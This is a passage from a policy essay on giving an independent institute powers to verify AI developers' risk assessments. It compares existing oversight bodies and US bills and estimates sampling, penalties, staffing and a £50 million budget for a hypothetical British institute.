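| AI models in Britain | AI Security Institute | Re-testing | None | State grant | The developer decides |
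| AI in South Korea | Science ministry | Little checking so far | Documents and premises, after a suspicion or complaint | State budget | An order, then a fine of about $20,000 |
| Anthropic's research speed | METR | Evidence | None | METR, unpaid by Anthropic | Publicity, with redactions |

Outside bodies have generally been most effective at verifying firms' claims when they controlled something the firm wanted. A drug company gives the FDA its patient data because it can't sell the drug otherwise. But the FAA had similar power over Boeing and still approved the 737 MAX without understanding the software. Britain's AI institute has skilled testers but no powers, and it has found serious weaknesses in models whenever developers have given it access.

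Who chooses the inspector or auditor seems to matter more than who pays. Banks pay for the ECB's inspectors but can't choose them, whereas a New York employer both chooses and pays its auditor.

### Seven powers

An institute would need seven powers to avoid the failures in these cases.

| Power | Problem without it |
|---|---|
| Receive assessments | EU providers usually keep the technical documentation for high-risk systems in their own files, where nobody questions it. |
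| Demand evidence | Auditors in New York could not compare employers' published ratios with the applicant records. |
| Test systems | Britain's early access to American models lapsed when the White House asked developers to wait. |
| Enter premises | The EU's AI Office may never learn of tests that a developer ran and did not report. |
| Require correction | The Dutch Court of Audit could only recommend that the police check their crime forecasts for bias. |
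| Penalise false statements | A European deployer that files a false rights assessment unprompted may escape the fine for false information. |
| Publish | Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. |

The details of these powers matter as much as the list. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the British campaign group ControlAI, sets out some of these details. The bill's main purpose is to ban AI systems that could overpower the state, with sentences of up to life in prison, but an institute could use similar inspection powers without the ban.

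The bill would let inspectors enter the premises of a firm with monitoring duties even if they did not suspect an offence. They could therefore inspect firms at random, which South Korean officials cannot do. The government could also issue a preservation notice forbidding a firm to delete or alter specified records. Without such notices, a developer that ran four tests and reported one could delete its records of the other three while the institute was still asking about them.

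Inspectors could also test a model without the developer watching, except where they needed technical help, and bar the developer from keeping the test's design or detailed results. These limits would stop the developer from training its next model on the test questions, but they would also make a mistaken finding hard to challenge. So an institute could let an independent expert examine both the test and the developer's objections, and a court could hear appeals.

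Inspectors would handle valuable secrets, and a leaked frontier model could itself be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that only some team members see the most sensitive material. They also want test environments that prevent the company from influencing the tests.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

If the institute can require a correction, should it also be able to stop a product? According to press reports, the British government planned in 2024 to put its AI institute on a statutory basis. The Tony Blair Institute's joint position paper, *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), supported making the AI institute independent by law but opposed making it a regulator.

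The paper's main argument was that a regulatory role would undermine trust between the institute and developers, who work with it because they respect its technical expertise. It recommended that the institute concentrate on methods and standards and leave most routine evaluations to others. It suggested as a model the National Data Guardian, which gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. The paper acknowledged that frontier AI might eventually need its own regulator.

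ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making the institute the regulator. It would issue separate licences for training runs above 10²⁵ calculations, large data centres, and applications built on licensed models. A board could order a model's shutdown. ControlAI's later bill instead gives the enforcement powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate them to a public authority.

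The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) also recommended that the British institute, along with industry regulators, be able to block releases. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access the British institute had asked for. It warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another.

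Access has improved since then, which somewhat supports the argument from trust. But the FDA's dealings with drug companies suggest that a regulator can keep that trust too.

A better reason to separate the two jobs is that an official who has approved a product, or wants to, may be reluctant to publicise evidence against it. FDA managers let advisers vote on the antibiotic Ketek without telling them that inspectors had found fraud in its largest trial. If the inspectors had worked for a separate body with its own right to publish, the advisers would probably have known about the fraud.

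A regulator that is separate from the tester can ignore the tester's findings. A reasonable compromise would be to let the institute order corrections to the assessment and let a regulator decide what happens to the product. In the lender's case, the institute would order the lender to correct the error rate in its assessment from 12% to 21%, and the financial supervisor would decide whether the lender could keep using the model. The supervisor would have to reply within a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, and publish its reasons.

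Most countries have no equivalent supervisor for frontier models, so the law would have to give somebody the power to pause a release. ControlAI's bill usefully limits its version of this power. An emergency direction could last at most six months, and a minister who wanted to renew it would have to give Parliament the reasons.

### American bills and state laws

US legislators disagree about who should do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. The table also includes two existing state laws.

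| Proposal or law | Who tests the model | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | A published transparency report |
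| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A published safety protocol |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, under that draft, independent companies would regularly evaluate whether developers were doing enough to reduce risks. The version introduced in July was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

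Private verifiers could add capacity faster than the government can hire, but their independence depends on who selects and pays them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. The paper proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that auditors would not depend on the developers they audit.

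The verifiers would also need methods. In a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, need methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to the bills. A government could start with claims that auditors can already test, such as whether a developer followed its own release rules, and add others as methods improve.

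The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a body that can verify developers' assessments. Evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release. CAISI, the American counterpart of the national institutes, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency authority, but they are still asking experts to comment on the text.

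Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately. At the pace the British institute has measured, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about twelve times longer before the evaluators began work.

The bills' prospects depend on the next Congress. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before it meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Fifty-six senators are too few to overcome a filibuster on their own. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

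According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms such as addiction to AI.

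Neither law requires developers to submit to outside tests. A false statement is illegal, but without such tests the state may discover it only if an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

### Levels of assurance

Any law that requires audits must also specify how thorough they should be. Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance are the most detailed proposal for frontier developers. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are for a whole audit.

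| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditors could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability. |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | The company's tests were reproducible and it followed its release rules. |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The company has not hidden a major training run. |
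| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The company is not deceiving the auditors, even on a small scale. |

Level 1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audits. Private firms would do most of the auditing, and a government-backed body would audit those firms, as one already does for American accounting firms.

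Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a developer may control its best-known product well but not an internal model with wider permissions. An impact assessment usually describes one system, so an institute that checked only the systems in the assessments it received could miss a developer's riskiest model.

### An illustration: 400 assessments a year

Suppose a British institute receives 400 assessments a year, 380 on ordinary systems such as the lender's and 20 that are risk reports on frontier models. Its staff read all 400, trace 80 to the underlying evidence, and re-test 12 of those 80 on site. The figures that follow are illustrative, with some taken from the earlier cases and others assumed.

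#### How many to check at random

If 5% of the assessments contain an important false claim, each random pick has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that *n* picks are all sound is about 0.95ⁿ. For 59 picks this is 4.8%, so the institute has a 95% chance of drawing at least one false assessment. (The exact chance is about 96%, because the institute would not pick the same assessment twice.)

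The institute therefore chooses 59 of its 80 evidence checks at random. It can use the other 21 for frontier models, complaints and suspicious claims.

The institute can use this sample to learn that false assessments are common, but not to remove them all. If 5% of the 400 assessments were false, it would draw three of the 20 false ones on average. If 1% were false, it would have a 45% chance of drawing at least one.

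The calculation also assumes that checkers always recognise a false claim. If they recognise only 60% of false claims, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 83%, and the institute would need 99 checks to get back to 95%. The institute can therefore gain more from improving its checks than from doing more of them.

#### When lying stops paying

A firm that cares only about money will lie unless the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain it expects from lying.

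Suppose the lender claims to employ four loan officers to re-examine rejected applications but employs only one, which saves it €150,000 a year. It has a 59 in 400 chance of being randomly checked. If the checker would spot the lie 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 11.8%. The penalty must then exceed about €1.27 million to make the lie unprofitable on average.

With the same chance of detection, South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 would deter only a lie worth less than $2,400. If the lender repeats its lie for five years, its chance of being caught at least once rises to 47%, so a penalty covering every year of the lie would deter the lender much better.

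A frontier developer might gain a great deal by lying to launch early. If a lie brought the launch forward by a month and that month was worth $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed $125 million to deter it, even if inspection were certain and caught 80% of lies. The million-dollar fines in California and New York are far too small to do this. A fine based on turnover or a power to delay the release could be enough.

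Penalties do little to prevent honest mistakes, such as the analyst's decision to remove incomplete loan files, and overly harsh ones may discourage firms from admitting errors. The institute should reserve large fines for knowing or reckless falsehoods and should not fine a firm that corrects its assessment before an inspection begins. ControlAI's bill includes a self-reporting scheme for the same reason.

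#### Staff

METR's November review of Anthropic covered one question and took about 2.5 people 11 weeks, or roughly 138 person-days. A frontier risk report might contain four claims that each need as much work to check, about weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment and automated research. Re-testing all four would take about 550 person-days, compared with the 140 that the illustration allows for an ordinary system.

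| Task | Number | Days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read for completeness and reasoning | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Trace to evidence | 80 | 30 | 2,400 |
| Re-test an ordinary system on site | 6 | 140 | 840 |
| Re-test a frontier model on site | 6 | 550 | 3,300 |
| Follow up changes, incidents, complaints and results in use | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | | | 12,540 |

At 220 working days a year, this work would take 57 full-time checkers. Another 20 people would develop tests and tools, and 23 would work in law, security, management and support, for a total of 100.

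Follow-up takes more time than any other task. An institute that left it out would need a smaller budget but would never find out that the lender had begun using its model to cut existing customers' credit limits.

#### Money

Britain's institute has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, so the illustration uses the midpoint, £105,000. The PRA, the British bank supervisor, spends about £250,000 per post, including buildings, computers and other running costs.

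| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 100 staff | £105,000 each, plus 40% for pensions and payroll taxes | £14.7 million |
| Other running costs | Enough to reach the PRA's cost per post | £10.3 million |
| Computing | £1 million per frontier re-test, £4 million for the rest | £10 million |
| Outside specialists | Ten reports at the PRA's average of £0.5 million | £5 million |
| Secure facilities for unreleased models | Assumption | £5 million |
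| Legal disputes, whistleblower channel and outside audit | Assumption | £5 million |
| Total | | £50 million |

That is an average of £125,000 per assessment, although the institute would spend far more on testing a frontier model than on reading a form. The cost of computing is the least certain, since it depends on the size of the models and whether developers have to provide the hardware. An allowance of £1 million for each frontier re-test is fairly generous, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more.

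Re-testing all 20 frontier models would add about £23 million to the £50 million budget. If outside specialists cost as much as the Financial Conduct Authority's, which average £2.5 million a report, the institute would need another £20 million. Together, these would bring the budget to about £93 million. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, so £50 million is probably near the low end.

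Britain's existing institute receives £66 million a year, which it spends on testing and research. If it took on 400 assessments without a larger budget, it would have to give up much of that work.

### A levy or a grant

The government could raise the £50 million from taxes or from a levy on the firms. A levy would grow with the industry and would not depend on an annual decision by ministers, some of whom may be trying to attract the same firms to the country. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions. It also wanted the British AI safety institute to publish more about its funding, since the government had allocated that body £400 million to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to prepare existing regulators for AI.

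If six frontier developers account for half the cost, each would pay about £4.2 million a year, somewhat more than the $4.6 million the FDA charges for one drug application. This is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. The other half, divided among 380 ordinary assessments, comes to about £66,000 each, which could be more than a small lender or charity spent on its AI system.

A combination of fees and a grant would work better. Frontier developers would pay the cost of their own supervision, large deployers would pay according to their size, and the grant would cover the cost of supervising public agencies and small firms. The grant would also keep the institute from depending on six payers, one of which might threaten to leave the country. American law similarly sets a minimum taxpayer contribution to drug review.

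Firms should owe the levy regardless of what the institute finds, and they should have no part in setting the institute's deadlines or choosing its staff. The law should contain the formula for calculating the levy, to avoid a dispute like the one over the EU's platform fees. The institute will also need a grant for its first year or two, because it has to hire people before it has any firms to charge.

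### Safeguards against a ceremonial role

An institute with all these powers and £50 million could still spend its time reading documents and writing letters instead of using its powers, though the law can make this harder.

An outside body, such as the national statistics office, should draw the random sample after firms have filed their assessments, so that the institute's managers can't quietly spare a well-connected company. The draw should include firms that have declared their systems low-risk or exempt, which is how Dutch agencies classified most of theirs.

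Firms should file their assessments early enough for the institute's check to affect the launch, perhaps 60 days before it. For frontier models, the deadline should also apply to internal use, because much of the danger begins there. If the institute misses its own deadline, the public register should list the assessment as unverified rather than approved.

After each check, the institute should publish which claims it confirmed, which it found to be false and which it could not verify, with its reasons and the level of checking it reached. The firm should have time to correct factual errors in the draft and to ask for redactions, but the institute should decide what to remove. If managers overrule an inspector, the published report should include the inspector's objection.

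Findings should also expire when circumstances change. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. The lender's model would be reassessed if it were put to a new use, and a frontier model would be reassessed if it gained access to new tools or its filter were weakened. A similar rule at the FAA would have required Boeing to submit a new safety analysis when it made the 737 MAX's software more powerful.

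Employees will sometimes know that a claim is false long before an inspector does. They need a confidential way to tell the institute without first raising the matter with their managers. ControlAI's bill would protect people from prosecution for reporting in good faith and make retaliation against them a crime. The institute should publish how many reports it receives and how many lead to an inspection, without details that could identify anyone.

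Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, so that nobody audits a company they have just left or joins one they have just audited. But Britain's institute has recruited some of its best people from developers, and a long ban would discourage others. One solution is to bar inspectors for a year from joining any firm they have assessed, and to pay them during that year. If five people left on these terms each year, paying them would cost about £525,000, or 1% of the budget.

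Finally, the state's auditor should check the institute. Each year, the auditor could repeat 20 of the institute's reviews, plant known errors in others, and report to parliament how many errors the institute missed. This would test the illustration's assumption that inspectors spot 80% of lies. If they spotted only 40%, penalties would have to double to deter the same firms.
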